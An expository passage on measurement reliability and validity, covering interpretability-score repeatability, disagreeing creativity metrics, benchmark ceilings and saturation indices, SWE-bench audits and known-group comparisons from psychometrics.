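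### Steady averages and unsteady rankings

The same problem arises with tools for interpreting language models. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, each active on certain kinds of text. To interpret a feature, researchers often show a second language model some text on which the feature is active and ask for a short description. Another model then uses the description to predict where else the feature will be active. More accurate predictions give the feature a higher interpretability score. Researchers use average scores to compare types of autoencoder, and individual scores to choose features worth studying.

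van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested how well four versions of this score repeat. They used features from two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and aimed for about 250 features per experiment. They varied one part of the procedure at a time:

- the draw of ten example texts, taken at random from the 100 on which the feature was most active (five draws)
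- the corpus that supplied the texts (four corpora)
- the model that wrote the description (two models)
- the wording of the description (the original and three paraphrases)

In the ICC, the features take the place of people. The table gives Apertus-8B's results on the detection score, which measures how well a model can use a feature's description to tell texts that activate the feature from texts that don't. The last column compares the overlap between lists of the ten best features with the overlap expected by chance.

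| What varied | Range of average scores | ICC | Top-ten overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw of example texts | 0.599–0.604 | 0.07 | 1.0 times chance |
| Model writing the description | 0.617–0.623 | 0.85 | 6.1 times chance |
| Wording of the description | 0.698–0.703 | 0.93 | 43.8 times chance |

The average moved by no more than 0.006 in any of the three experiments, but the ICC ranged from almost 0 to more than 0.9. In the experiment with different draws, the ten most interpretable features changed almost entirely from one draw to the next. The lists overlapped no more than two random lists of ten would, which is 0.6 of a feature on average when there are about 160 features.

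Averaging over many features is enough to produce this steadiness. Within each draw, the scores had a standard deviation of about 0.05. The average of 160 unrelated numbers with that spread has a standard error of 0.05/√160, or about 0.004, so five averages between 0.599 and 0.604 are unsurprising even if every individual score is random. Similarly, a benchmark average over thousands of questions can be very steady while the scores on individual questions are mostly noise.

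The scores had nearly the same spread in the experiments in the first two rows. They repeated well when two different models wrote descriptions from the same texts, but hardly at all when the texts changed, which suggests that the scores depended more on the particular texts than on the feature. Detection used only about 20 texts per feature, so sorting one text differently changes the score by 0.05, as much as the standard deviation between features. Such coarse scores also produce many ties, which may account for some of the poor overlap between top-ten lists.

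All five draws produced nearly the same description of one Pythia-160M feature, as algebraic equations and variable assignments. Its detection score was 0.65 every time, but its simulation score, the correlation between predicted and actual activity, ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Checking only the descriptions or the detection score would have missed this variation.

Averages can also vary between draws. The average simulation score on Pythia-160M ranged from −0.12 to 0.52 over the five draws. Random differences in the texts drawn for each feature should largely cancel out over more than 200 features, and the five draws came in the same order on both language models, so the draws probably differed in some way that affected all the features together. Such a shift lowers the ICC but doesn't change the ranking, so it can't explain why the top-ten lists for simulation overlapped no more than chance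 would predict.

The effect of changing the corpus is harder to interpret, because a feature that represents programming syntax ought to score differently on computer code and on Wikipedia. Van der Ben and colleagues therefore point to the comparison between the Pile and C4, two large collections of general web text. Even between these two, the top-ten lists for simulation overlapped less than chance would predict, which is difficult to attribute to specialised features.

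They also compared three types of autoencoder. The type accounted for no more than about 15% of the variance in any of the four scores, less than the combined share from choices about how to run the evaluation. A difference between two papers' autoencoders could therefore easily come from differences in procedure. The three types might be about equally interpretable, so the small share doesn't show that the scores are insensitive to interpretability. Testing for insensitivity requires features that ought to score badly, such as those of an untrained network.

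### Consistent metrics that disagree

Conversely, metrics can repeat almost perfectly and still give conflicting results for the property they are supposed to measure. *One Model, Many Modes* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026), a paper on prompting language models to be more creative, checked this for measures of diversity and novelty. Diversity is how much ten responses to the same prompt differ from one another, and novelty is how much a response differs from the model's usual responses.

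Chen and colleagues measured each property in three ways. A language model acting as a judge gave scores from 1 to 5. An embedding metric turned each response into a vector and measured the distance between vectors. An n-gram metric calculated the share of a response's words that fell outside any run of five or more words also found in the comparison texts. The data were 58,090 responses from 60 conditions, which combined three models, four datasets and five ways of generating responses.

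To estimate reliability, they split the prompts in half at random 500 times and compared the 60 conditions' average scores on the two halves. The rank correlation was between 0.969 and 0.989 for all six metrics. The correlations between different metrics, over the same 60 conditions, were lower:

| Pair of metrics | Diversity | Novelty |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and embedding | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| Judge and n-gram | 0.55 | 0.73 |
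| Embedding and n-gram | 0.67 | 0.72 |

For novelty, the judge and the embedding metric are nearly interchangeable at this level. The metrics agreed much less about which of ten responses to the same prompt was the most novel, with correlations of 0.32 to 0.38. For diversity, every pair showed moderate agreement between conditions.

Noise can't explain much of this disagreement. Correcting the lowest correlation, 0.55, for unreliability raises it only to 0.56. The same correction makes a large difference to the laboratory tasks. It raised the correlation Hedge and colleagues found between people's stop-signal and go/no-go scores from 0.52 to 0.90, and the one between the flanker and Stroop effects from 0.14 to 0.25. When two reliable metrics disagree, at least one of them must be responding consistently to something that doesn't affect the other.

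Both metrics could still be good. Two metrics with a correlation of 0.55 could each have a correlation of up to 0.88 with true diversity, if the other things that affect them push their scores in opposite directions. Alternatively, one of them could have nothing to do with diversity. Chen and colleagues conclude that each metric captures a somewhat different aspect and sensibly report all three, but the reliability figures can't show that all of those aspects are part of creativity.

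The n-gram metric for novelty also shows that a metric can be reliable overall but insensitive over part of its range. It approached its maximum once the judge's score reached 2 or 3 out of 5, while embedding distance kept rising until the score reached 5. The n-gram metric therefore barely distinguishes responses the judge rates moderately novel from those it rates very novel. Its split-half correlation was still 0.980, probably because some of the 60 conditions mostly reproduced the model's usual responses and were easy to tell from the rest.

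Different models can give different scores under the same rating instructions. The judge, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, produced diversity scores with a split-half correlation of 0.969. When four other language models rated 95 sets of responses under the same instructions, their ratings agreed only weakly with Gemini's, with weighted kappas of 0.24 to 0.30. Gemini's ratings were also 0.6 to 1.2 points higher on average. Part of the gap between the correlation and the kappas arises because the correlation is based on averages over many prompts, while the kappas compare ratings of single sets. But adding prompts would not remove consistent differences between judges in how high they rate or what they count as diverse.

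### Testing whether the consistency comes from a bias

Researchers who evaluate search engines have studied such problems for decades. In 2000, Buckley and Voorhees introduced the swap rate, which is how often the order of two systems reverses from one set of queries to another. In 2006, Sakai proposed measuring a metric's discriminative power by the proportion of system pairs whose scores differ significantly. This test is more demanding than checking for steady averages, and a metric that gave every search engine the same score would fail it.

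Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *The Effect of Pooling and Evaluation Depth on Metric Stability*, treated discriminative power as a form of stability, since a significant difference on one set of queries is likely to recur on another. They illustrated its main weakness with a hypothetical metric that ranks search engines by name. This metric would put the engines in the same order on every query, and every difference between them would be significant, but it wouldn't measure how good the engines are.

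They worried about this because studies kept finding one popular metric, nDCG, more stable than its rivals. nDCG gives credit for each relevant document in a list of results, with more credit near the top, and divides the total by the best score possible for that query. On five test collections, an average of 70% of pairs of systems differed significantly when measured with nDCG, compared with 65% for rank-biased precision, a similar metric, at a common setting, and 59% for the proportion of relevant documents in the first ten results.

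The advantage might have come from a bias. Nobody can check every document for relevance to every query, so assessors typically judge only the top 100 results from some of the competing systems, and everything else counts as irrelevant. But evaluations often score the top 1,000 results. Beyond the first 100, a system gets credit only for documents that another system ranked highly enough for an assessor to see. Similar systems could therefore raise one another's scores on every query. Before normalization, nDCG places 82% of its weight on results 101 to 1,000, compared with 0.5% for rank-biased precision at that common setting.

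Webber and colleagues compared this explanation with two others: that dividing by the best possible score made nDCG more stable, and that results lower in the list contained real information about quality. To separate the three, they added the division to rank-biased precision and removed it from nDCG, and they varied both how many results the assessors judged and how many the metrics counted. Counting results beyond those that assessors had judged did not seem to favour similar systems in a misleading way. The number of results a metric counted mattered more than which metric it was, and nDCG kept a slight advantage under a range of conditions.

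Changing the depth from ten results to 1,000 altered the rankings more than changing the metric did. On 129 sets of results, different metrics computed on the first ten results produced similar rankings, with an average Kendall correlation (a measure of how often two rankings put pairs in the same order) of 0.905. The average between the same metric at ten results and at 1,000 was 0.773. A finding that nDCG is stable at one depth therefore may not hold at another.

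Choosing a metric only for its stability can also mean giving up some ability to tell systems apart. Valcarce, Bellogín and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing ranking metrics in top-N recommendation*, measured these two properties separately for systems that recommend items such as films. They called a metric robust if it behaved similarly after they removed some of the data on what users liked. Precision, the proportion of recommended items that are relevant, was very robust, but nDCG was the best at separating systems.

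Repeating a measurement is most conclusive when the results change. If rankings change with every new draw of texts, as they did for the interpretability scores, a single draw is not a sound basis for choosing the best features, whatever the scores were meant to measure. Noise is no longer the main concern when the rankings repeat, but a stable bias would repeat too. Webber and colleagues could test for bias because they suspected a particular one and could vary the conditions that would produce it. Rerunning nDCG on new queries, with assessors following the same procedure, would have reproduced the bias.

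## Leaderboard evidence of ceilings and saturation

A leaderboard lists many models' scores on the same benchmark, so readers can check whether the benchmark still separates them. Often the best few models have nearly the same score. This can be a ceiling effect, where the questions are so easy for these models that a better one could barely score higher. But the models may also be equally good, or mistakes in the benchmark may keep every model below 100%.

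### How a ceiling hides improvement

Test designers often assume that the chance P of a correct answer follows a logistic curve, which depends on how far a model's ability θ exceeds the question's difficulty β:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

The table shows what happens on a benchmark of 1,000 equally difficult questions when a model's ability rises by half a unit.

| Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gain in points | Standard error before | Gain in standard errors | Information per question |
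|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 62.2% | 12.2 | 1.58 | 7.7 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 86.8% | 6.8 | 1.26 | 5.4 | 0.16 |
| 95% | 96.9% | 1.9 | 0.69 | 2.8 | 0.0475 |
| 99% | 99.4% | 0.4 | 0.31 | 1.2 | 0.0099 |

The standard error falls towards the top of the scale, so high scores look steadier than mid-range ones, but the gain falls faster. At 95%, the benchmark would need about 7,800 questions to show the improvement as clearly as 1,000 questions do at 50%. Comparing two separate models is harder still, because the second model's score also has error. The half-unit difference is then 5.6 standard errors for models around 50% and 2.2 for models around 95%.

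A ceiling can make a metric look stable across datasets. Suppose legal questions are half a unit harder than news questions on a log-odds scale. A middling model that scores 62% on news would score 50% on law, while a strong model that scores 97% on news would score 95% on law. The strong model's scores look robust to the change of subject, but difficulty rose by the same amount for both models.

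The last column gives the item information, P(1 − P), which measures how much one answer reveals about a model's ability. Stanford AIMS Lab explains that it peaks when the model has an even chance of answering correctly, and that it adds up across questions. A hundred questions with a 50% chance of a correct answer give about as much information as 526 questions at 95%, or 2,500 at 99%. The formula is symmetrical, so questions that are much too hard reveal as little as questions that are much too easy, and a benchmark on which every model scores 1% will also make the models look alike.

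Medical researchers commonly use a simpler check, in which a questionnaire has a ceiling effect if more than 15% of people get the best possible score and a floor effect if more than 15% get the worst. Ramisetty, Kwon and Mohtadi (2015), in *Patient-reported outcome measures for hip preservation surgery*, applied this to six questionnaires about hip problems. In one study they reviewed, 28% of patients had the best possible score for daily activities between one and two years after surgery, and 16% had it for sport. Some of these patients may have recovered completely, but the questionnaire could not have recorded any further improvement. Many of its questions came from an older questionnaire for less active people, which may be why younger surgical patients scored so well on them.

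The 15% rule doesn't carry over directly to leaderboards. A benchmark may be unable to separate five models that all score about 95%, even though none of them reaches the maximum. Its ability to separate them depends on the gaps between their scores and on the number of questions.

### An index of saturation for 60 benchmarks

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) tries to measure how widespread the problem is. It calls a benchmark saturated if the best models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are approaching the highest level the benchmark seems to allow. If the best models are indistinguishable but their scores are not near that level, the benchmark has stagnated. A better kind of model might end stagnation, but it could raise scores only slightly on a saturated benchmark.

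Their index compares the best score on the leaderboard, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅:

SE² = [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / n^α

Index = exp[−(s₁ − s₅)² / SE²]

Here n is the number of test questions. Setting α to 1 gives the usual standard error of a difference between two independent scores. Akhtar and colleagues set it to 0.5, so a benchmark with 10,000 questions counts as if it had 100. The index is 1 when the two scores are identical and approaches 0 as the gap grows relative to the noise. Akhtar and colleagues call values of at least 0.7 high, at least 0.9 very high, and below 0.01 very low.

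The researchers started with 190 benchmarks from 61 reports by AI developers such as OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. They kept text-only benchmarks that developers used often and that had an up-to-date leaderboard, and added others to cover more languages and formats. Of the final 60, 29 had high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high.

The index measures only whether the top scores are close together. Akhtar and colleagues use the best observed score as their estimate of the ceiling, so the best model is at the ceiling by definition, even if it got only 40% of the questions right. They acknowledge that a high index can occur at low scores and that such cases are closer to stagnation. The leading models therefore have similar scores on the 29 benchmarks, but the index alone doesn't show how many of those benchmarks leave no room for improvement.

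Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, plotted the same index against the best score on each benchmark, which helps separate the two. The mathematics benchmarks with high saturation all had nearly perfect top scores. Most writing benchmarks had top scores well below the maximum, yet all but one of these also had high saturation. Majumdar suggests that no model can score perfectly on writing because good writing depends on things a prompt leaves out, such as the reader's taste. That may be right, but an insensitive judge that gives all competent writing about 80% would produce the same plateau.

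### How far the verdict depends on one setting

If the best model on a benchmark of 10,000 questions scores 0.95 and the fifth best scores 0.93, the index depends almost entirely on α.

| α | Questions counted | Standard error of the gap | Gap in standard errors | Index | Saturation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.336 | 0.06 | 0.996 | Very high |
| 0.5 (default) | 100 | 0.034 | 0.60 | 0.70 | High |
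| 1 | 10,000 | 0.0034 | 6.0 | Practically 0 | Very low |

A gap of six standard errors would usually count as a clear difference, yet the default setting classifies the benchmark as highly saturated. The usual standard error may also be too large here, because the models answer the same questions. If the weaker model misses every question the stronger one misses and 200 more, the gap is about 14 standard errors.

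Akhtar and colleagues chose 0.5 because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and the largest would otherwise hardly ever count as saturated. This reason has some merit, since with 300,000 questions a gap of 0.2 points can be statistically clear and still not matter. But the natural remedy is to decide how large a gap matters and check whether the benchmark can detect it. Inflating the noise confuses a small difference with an uncertain one. It also makes "high saturation" mean different things on different benchmarks. The label requires a gap of less than about 1.9 ordinary standard errors with 100 questions, but less than about 6 with 10,000.

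Akhtar and colleagues tested how the settings affect their results. Changing α from 0.5 to 1 left the order of the benchmarks much the same, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 18.3% of the benchmarks kept their label. With α at 0, the correlation was 0.88 and 23.3% kept their label. Comparing the best score with the third best instead of the fifth gave a correlation of 0.92, and 48.3% kept their label. They point out that most benchmarks moved only to a neighbouring category. Still, raising α can only lower the index, so the count of 29 would fall if every question counted in full. The index is a reasonable way to rank benchmarks by how close their top scores are, but the claim that nearly half of benchmarks are saturated depends on the choice of α.

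The same formula affects one of their main findings, that larger test sets are less saturated. With top scores of 0.95 and 0.93 and the default setting, the index is 0.97 for 100 questions, 0.70 for 10,000 and 0.03 for a million. So some of the association between size and saturation is built into the index. That part reflects a real property of larger tests, which can detect smaller differences, but it doesn't explain how models come to have similar scores.

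Age was the other property consistently associated with saturation in a regression that included test-set size and other properties. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, but this difference was not statistically significant on its own. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that developers gradually optimise their models for a fixed target. Models have also improved in general since the older benchmarks came out, which would saturate more of those benchmarks even if no one targeted them.

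They found no meaningful difference in saturation between benchmarks with public and private test questions, and concluded that secrecy doesn't prevent saturation. But only four of the 60 benchmarks had private questions. If two of those four were saturated, a 95% confidence interval for the true proportion would run from about 7% to 93%, so private test sets could help a great deal or not at all. The comparison between 28 benchmarks with multiple-choice or similar formats and 31 with open-ended answers is better balanced, and also showed no meaningful difference. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of comparable age.

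### The same benchmark with weaker and stronger models

A leaderboard compares different models, so it can't easily show whether a benchmark has become less sensitive or the models have become more alike. *SimGuide* (Shah, 2026) made the same changes to the input of three models and checked which effects a benchmark could detect on each.

The benchmark consists of 47 planning tasks, such as booking travel, for nine invented users. Each user has two to five sets of preferences, such as for work or family life, which can conflict. In the standard version, the model gets each set separately, along with an instruction to resolve conflicts in order of priority. Another language model then scores, from 0 to 1, how well the plan respects the user's constraints. Shah compared this version with five others. The table gives the change in average score, followed in brackets by the smallest effect that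 the comparison had an 80% chance of detecting.

| Change to the standard version | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information about the user | −0.357 (0.112) | −0.367 (0.114) | −0.418 (0.154) |
| Five similar past decisions instead | −0.210 (0.108) | −0.205 (0.099) | −0.144 (0.097) |
| No instruction about conflicts | −0.209 (0.105) | −0.106 (0.055) | −0.066 (0.066) |
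| One merged profile, no instruction | −0.105 (0.080) | −0.064 (0.069) | −0.030 (0.058) |
| Worked examples added | +0.094 (0.078) | +0.028 (0.047) | +0.002 (0.017) |
| **Effects above the threshold** | **5 of 5** | **3 of 5** | **2 of 5** |
| **Standard score** | **0.710** | **0.828** | **0.954** |
| **Tasks with a perfect standard score** | **2 of 47** | **8 of 47** | **35 of 47** |

The benchmark detected every effect on the weakest model and fewer than half on the strongest. It still detected that Claude does badly without any information about the user, because removing that information pushes Claude's scores far below the ceiling. The effects it missed are those that leave Claude's scores near 1.

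The detection thresholds would be misleading by themselves. For worked examples, the threshold was 0.078 on Llama and 0.017 on Claude, which makes the test on Claude look more than four times as precise. Shah explains that Claude's threshold is lower because most tasks have a perfect score with or without the examples, so the difference between the two versions is nearly always zero. Claude could have gained at most 0.046, about half of what Llama gained.

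The ceiling may explain only part of the decline. On a logistic scale, the worked examples raised Llama's average by about half a unit. The same improvement would have raised GPT-4o's score by about 0.06 and Claude's by about 0.02, but they gained only 0.03 and 0.002, so the stronger models may really have benefited less. This is a rough check, since averages over tasks of varying difficulty don't follow one logistic curve, and the confidence interval for GPT-4o's gain (−0.004 to 0.063) just includes 0.06. Shah offers a plausible reason for a real difference, which is that the examples only illustrated constraints the models had already seen, and a strong model may not need the illustration.

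Shah also compared tasks within the three models. Worked examples raised scores by 0.061 on the half of the tasks with more room for improvement, and by 0.022 on the other half. The correlation between room for improvement and benefit was weak, at 0.24. Shah estimated room for improvement from two other versions of the input, because using the standard score itself would have inflated the correlation to 0.48. A task that scores low by chance tends to score higher the next time, even if the change being tested has no effect.

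### A plateau among the weaker models

Scores can also cluster far below the best possible score. Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues (2026), in *Response drift across frontier large language models*, asked 47 people to rate ten models' answers to 62 questions. The raters compared each answer with an expert reference answer and rated from 1 to 5 how faithfully it preserved the content. The researchers converted these ratings into deviations from the reference, from 0% (perfectly faithful) to 100% (completely unfaithful).

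Eight of the ten models had average deviations between 77.6% and 80.5%. Equivalence tests, which check whether a difference is smaller than a margin fixed in advance, showed that every pair among the eight differed by less than five points. With a stricter margin of three points, 24 of the 28 pairs still passed. The other two models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, did much better, with deviations of 47.0% and 49.4%, a large gap between the groups (Cohen's d = 1.89).

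The plateau that Aledhari and colleagues call a ceiling is a ceiling on deviation, so the eight models on it are the worse ones. The other two models scored much higher, so the ratings can register large differences between models, and the similarity of the eight can't be due to a limit on how well any model could do. But the eight had average ratings of 1.8 to 1.9, close to the bottom of the scale, so a floor effect may have hidden some differences among them.

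Saturation, like reliability, depends on which models are in the comparison. If faithfulness is one minus the deviation, Akhtar and colleagues' saturation index for all ten models is about 0.14, which is low. Without Claude and Gemini, it would be 0.99. A researcher who tested only the other eight models might have concluded that the evaluation was useless.

The meaning of the gap between the groups is less clear. An answer can be correct and still differ from the reference, as Aledhari and colleagues acknowledge. The participants collected the models' answers themselves before rating them, so they might have recognised some even though the researchers had removed the models' names. Automated measures of similarity to the reference showed a gap of only 1.2 points between Claude and ChatGPT, compared with 33.5 in the human ratings. Aledhari and colleagues infer that the automated measures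 miss real differences in quality, but a shared preference among raters for some models' style would also produce a gap that automated measures missed.

### Whether a near-perfect score means mastery

Akhtar and colleagues describe saturation as neutral, because the best models may have mastered what the benchmark tests. Saturation alone doesn't show that a benchmark has failed. A model that gets 99% of grade-school word problems right can probably do grade-school mathematics, and if that is what the benchmark is meant to measure, the model's score should be close to the maximum. The ceiling becomes a problem when the benchmark is used to compare models' general mathematical reasoning, because two models that both score 99% on school problems could perform very differently on research problems.

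Even for easy tasks, the usual score can overstate mastery. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions are grouped into 136 families of four, and those in each family test the same skill with different details. Each model answered every question six times. Kelly and colleagues then calculated how often one attempt would be correct, and how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers in total. The table shows the top five models with the margins of their 95% confidence intervals.

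| Model | One attempt correct | All 16 attempts correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% ± 1.5 | 92.4% ± 4.3 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% ± 1.5 | 86.9% ± 5.2 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% ± 1.5 | 85.8% ± 5.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% ± 1.6 | 83.4% ± 5.8 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% ± 1.7 | 80.5% ± 6.4 |

Scores of 96% to 98% fell to an average of 86%. Some drop was inevitable, since a model that is right 97.8% of the time and makes mistakes at random would get 16 answers in a row right only 70% of the time. The models did better than that because their mistakes clustered on particular questions. Across all 18 models in the study, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six attempts, and the rest from questions it got right only some of the time.

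The stricter score also spreads the models out, but it is only slightly better at ranking the leaders because the confidence intervals widen too. The gap between the first and fifth models grows from 2.2 points to 11.9, but, treating the scores as independent, only from about 1.9 standard errors to 3.0. On the same assumption, the gap between the second and fifth models stays at about 1.5 standard errors. Only two neighbouring pairs among the 18 models change places. Requiring consistency mainly changes what the score means, making it a better guide to whether someone can rely on a model.

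An average score close to 100% can hide a skill that models are still some way from mastering, so breaking the score down by question type is more revealing. Among the top nine models, the proportion of families with all 16 attempts correct ranged from 83% to 98% for mathematical and rule-following tasks, but from 62% to 90% for vision. Errors of visual perception caused about 73% of wrong answers.

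Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development, so these failure rates will be higher than for everyday questions. People given one try at the original question in each family answered 90.8% correctly, which is lower than the leading models' scores, and nobody measured how often a person would get all 16 right. The results show that the models are not perfectly reliable on easy tasks, but not that they are less reliable than people.

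### When the remaining mistakes belong to the benchmark

Models can also get stuck below 100% because the benchmark marks some correct answers as wrong. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming tasks from open-source projects. A model gets a description of a fault and the project's code, and its solution must pass a set of hidden tests. OpenAI released this version in 2024, after software engineers had removed many faulty tasks from the original SWE-bench, and it became a standard measure of coding ability.

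Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed by early 2026, and the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious problems in 59.4% of the tasks. Some tests failed working solutions because they required details missing from the description, such as a particular function name. Others checked for features that the model had no reason to add.

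That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. If no model could pass them fairly, the highest fair score would be about 84%, and the best models were already at 80.9%. The real limit is uncertain, because a lucky guess can pass some of these tests and OpenAI audited only the tasks that were difficult for o3. Still, a plateau around 80% could be a ceiling, even though a fifth of the tasks seem to be left to solve.

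Some models had also been trained on the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and its written reasoning for one of them included a detail that could only have come from outside the task. When OpenAI prompted models from three companies to recall the tasks, all of them reproduced parts of the original solutions or descriptions. Faulty tests lower scores and memorised answers raise them, so two models may have reached the same score in different ways. OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

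SWE-Bench Pro showed no sign of a plateau. Scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, so the benchmark did distinguish newer models from older ones. But OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation to use it. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken, and the engineers who reviewed those judged 249 of them broken. The other 482 tasks make up only 66% of the total, so a model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least 105 of the broken ones. A model could pass some broken tasks with an incomplete solution because the tests didn't check all of the work.

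## Whether the score separates groups known to differ

In a known-group comparison, researchers choose groups that they have good reason to think differ on the construct, then check whether the metric gives them different scores. If it does, and its scores are also steady across other datasets, the steadiness is less likely to be due to insensitivity. A leaderboard can't show whether five models with nearly the same score are equally good, because it has no information about their quality apart from the scores.

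### Attitudes to the church

*The Measurement of Attitude* (Thurstone and Chave, 1929) presented a scale for measuring attitudes to the church. The scale had 45 statements of opinion, chosen from a list of 130. Each statement had a numerical value, and a person's score was the average value of the statements they agreed with. Higher scores meant more hostility.

Thurstone and Chave also asked people whether they often went to church and whether they were active members. Frequent attenders and active members were both clearly more favourable to the church than other people, and divinity students were more favourable than any other group of students. These differences were expected, and they showed that the scale "does not give absurd results". Thurstone and Chave concluded that researchers could use it with some assurance on groups whose attitudes nobody knew in advance.

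The scale also gave similar averages for all four undergraduate years and for graduate students. On its own, this result could have come from a scale that measures nothing. Since the same scale separated churchgoers from other people, the year groups more likely had similar attitudes. They could still have differed by less than churchgoers differ from others, because the churchgoer comparison doesn't test whether the scale can detect smaller gaps.

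Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, used Thurstone and Chave's church scale to explain how group differences can support an interpretation of a test. Going to church is not the same as approving of it, so they expected only a rough match between attendance and scores. Finding no difference between attenders and non-attenders would have cast serious doubt on the scale, but a perfect separation would also have been suspicious, because it would have suggested that the scale measured attendance. In the original data, the odds were nearly ten to one that a person who reported frequent attendance or active membership would score in the favourable half of the scale, though a considerable number of attenders and members scored in the hostile half.

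Cronbach and Meehl similarly held that stability over time can count for or against a test, depending on the theory of the construct. They cite Porteus, who found that brain surgery impaired patients' performance on his maze test but not on conventional verbal tests. Porteus argued that the maze was therefore the better measure of the ability to plan. On that view, the stability of the verbal scores was a fault. The argument depends on the surgery having damaged the patients' planning. If it hadn't, the stable verbal scores were correct, and the maze scores fell for some other reason.

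Cronbach and Meehl list three possible explanations when an expected difference does not appear: the test doesn't measure the construct, the theory that predicted the difference is wrong, or the study was a poor test of the prediction. A missing difference is therefore strong evidence against a metric only if the other two explanations are unlikely.

### Choosing the groups

The grounds for choosing the groups should be independent of the metric. *Psychometric performance of the CFQ-R-8D compared to the EQ-5D-3L and SF-6D*, a study of quality-of-life measures for people with cystic fibrosis, divided patients by lung function, with cut-offs at 40% and 70% of the predicted value. For interpretability tools, a trained and an untrained network can serve as the groups.

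If researchers form the groups from the metric's own scores, the groups will differ even if the metric is worthless. For example, splitting a large set of normally distributed random numbers at the median gives two halves that differ by a Cohen's d of about 2.65.

*Automated Generation of Complexity-Validated Decision Scenarios Using Large Language Models* (2026) avoids this mistake in testing a score for the complexity of decision scenarios. The researchers told a language model to write simple, moderate or complex scenarios, then grouped the 4,238 results by instruction instead of by score. The average scores were 16.5, 30.0 and 43.5, and the grouping accounted for 59% of the variance. The researchers acknowledge that this shows the score reflects the requested complexity, but doesn't show that people find the complex scenarios harder.

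The groups may also be only partly independent of the metric. *What is the evidence for the performance of generic preference-based measures?* covers 180 known-group studies of general health questionnaires. Seventy-seven grouped people by severity and 44 compared patients with the general population, but seven formed their groups with another quality-of-life questionnaire. Someone who tends to answer gloomily will do so on both questionnaires, which could make equally healthy groups score differently. Nine studies grouped people by characteristics such as age or income, which the overview describes as inappropriate.

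It helps to repeat the test with groups defined by a different source. *Psychometric Evaluation of the PRO-CTCAE Average Composite Score*, a study of a symptom score for cancer patients, first compared the scores of patients who reported good physical functioning with those of patients who reported poor functioning. It then repeated the comparison with groups based on physicians' ratings of functioning.

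### Predicting the result

Researchers should predict the direction of the difference before they see the scores. With two groups, a metric that produces random scores has a 50% chance of putting them in the right order, so a correct direction is weak evidence by itself. With four groups, the chance of getting the whole order right is 1 in 24.

A prediction about the size of the difference between groups is more demanding. The cystic fibrosis researchers predicted that their measure would separate the groups better than two general health measures but less well than a symptom diary designed for the disease, so either too little or too much separation would have proved them wrong.

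Some groups differ so much that nearly any metric would separate them. *Functional Assessment of Chronic Illness Therapy-Fatigue is a reliable and valid measure* tested a fatigue questionnaire on people with ankylosing spondylitis, an inflammatory disease of the spine. It compared patients who rated their disease activity at 0 out of 10 with those who rated it at 10, and found that their scores differed by 1.17 to 1.63 standard deviations. A crude question about feeling unwell would probably have separated these patients too. The study also found a roughly linear relationship between fatigue scores and disease activity ratings across the whole range, which is better evidence because it includes patients whose ratings were close together.

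The groups used to test a metric should be about as hard to tell apart as the systems it will be used to compare. A metric that distinguishes a leading language model from one that produces gibberish may still be useless for choosing between two leading models.

### Ruling out other differences

Groups that differ on the construct usually differ in other ways too. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) describes how this can create a false difference between first-language groups. Suppose an automated scorer is correct on 60% of weak essays and 80% of stronger ones, whatever the writer's first language. If half of the essays in one language group are weak and only a tenth are weak in another, the scorer will be correct on 70% of the first group's essays and 78% of the second's. It seems to treat the groups differently, even though it is equally accurate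 for both at each level of quality.

The study's remedy is to compare the groups within each quality band. Researchers can also match individual cases or adjust for the other differences statistically. These methods account only for recorded differences.

Testing several unlike groups helps guard against other explanations for a difference in scores. Cronbach and Meehl discuss a personality scale for psychopathic traits, which gave high scores to hunters who had carelessly shot someone and to professional actors. High-school students whose classmates considered them irresponsible also scored more than a standard deviation above those considered responsible. Each result could have another cause, but it is hard to think of one that would explain all three.

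### Reporting the difference

Researchers should report how large the difference between groups is as well as whether it is significant. Only six of the 14 known-group studies in *The Dermatology Life Quality Index (DLQI) used as the benchmark*, a review of questionnaires for skin disease, reported effect sizes.

The table shows what different values of Cohen's d mean if scores in both groups are normally distributed with the same spread. The third column gives the chance that a random member of the higher-scoring group scores above a random member of the other. The last column gives the approximate group size needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

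| Cohen's d | Overlap of the two distributions | Chance of the right order | Members per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 92% | 56% | 392 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 64% | 63 |
| 0.8 | 69% | 71% | 25 |
| 1.0 | 62% | 76% | 16 |

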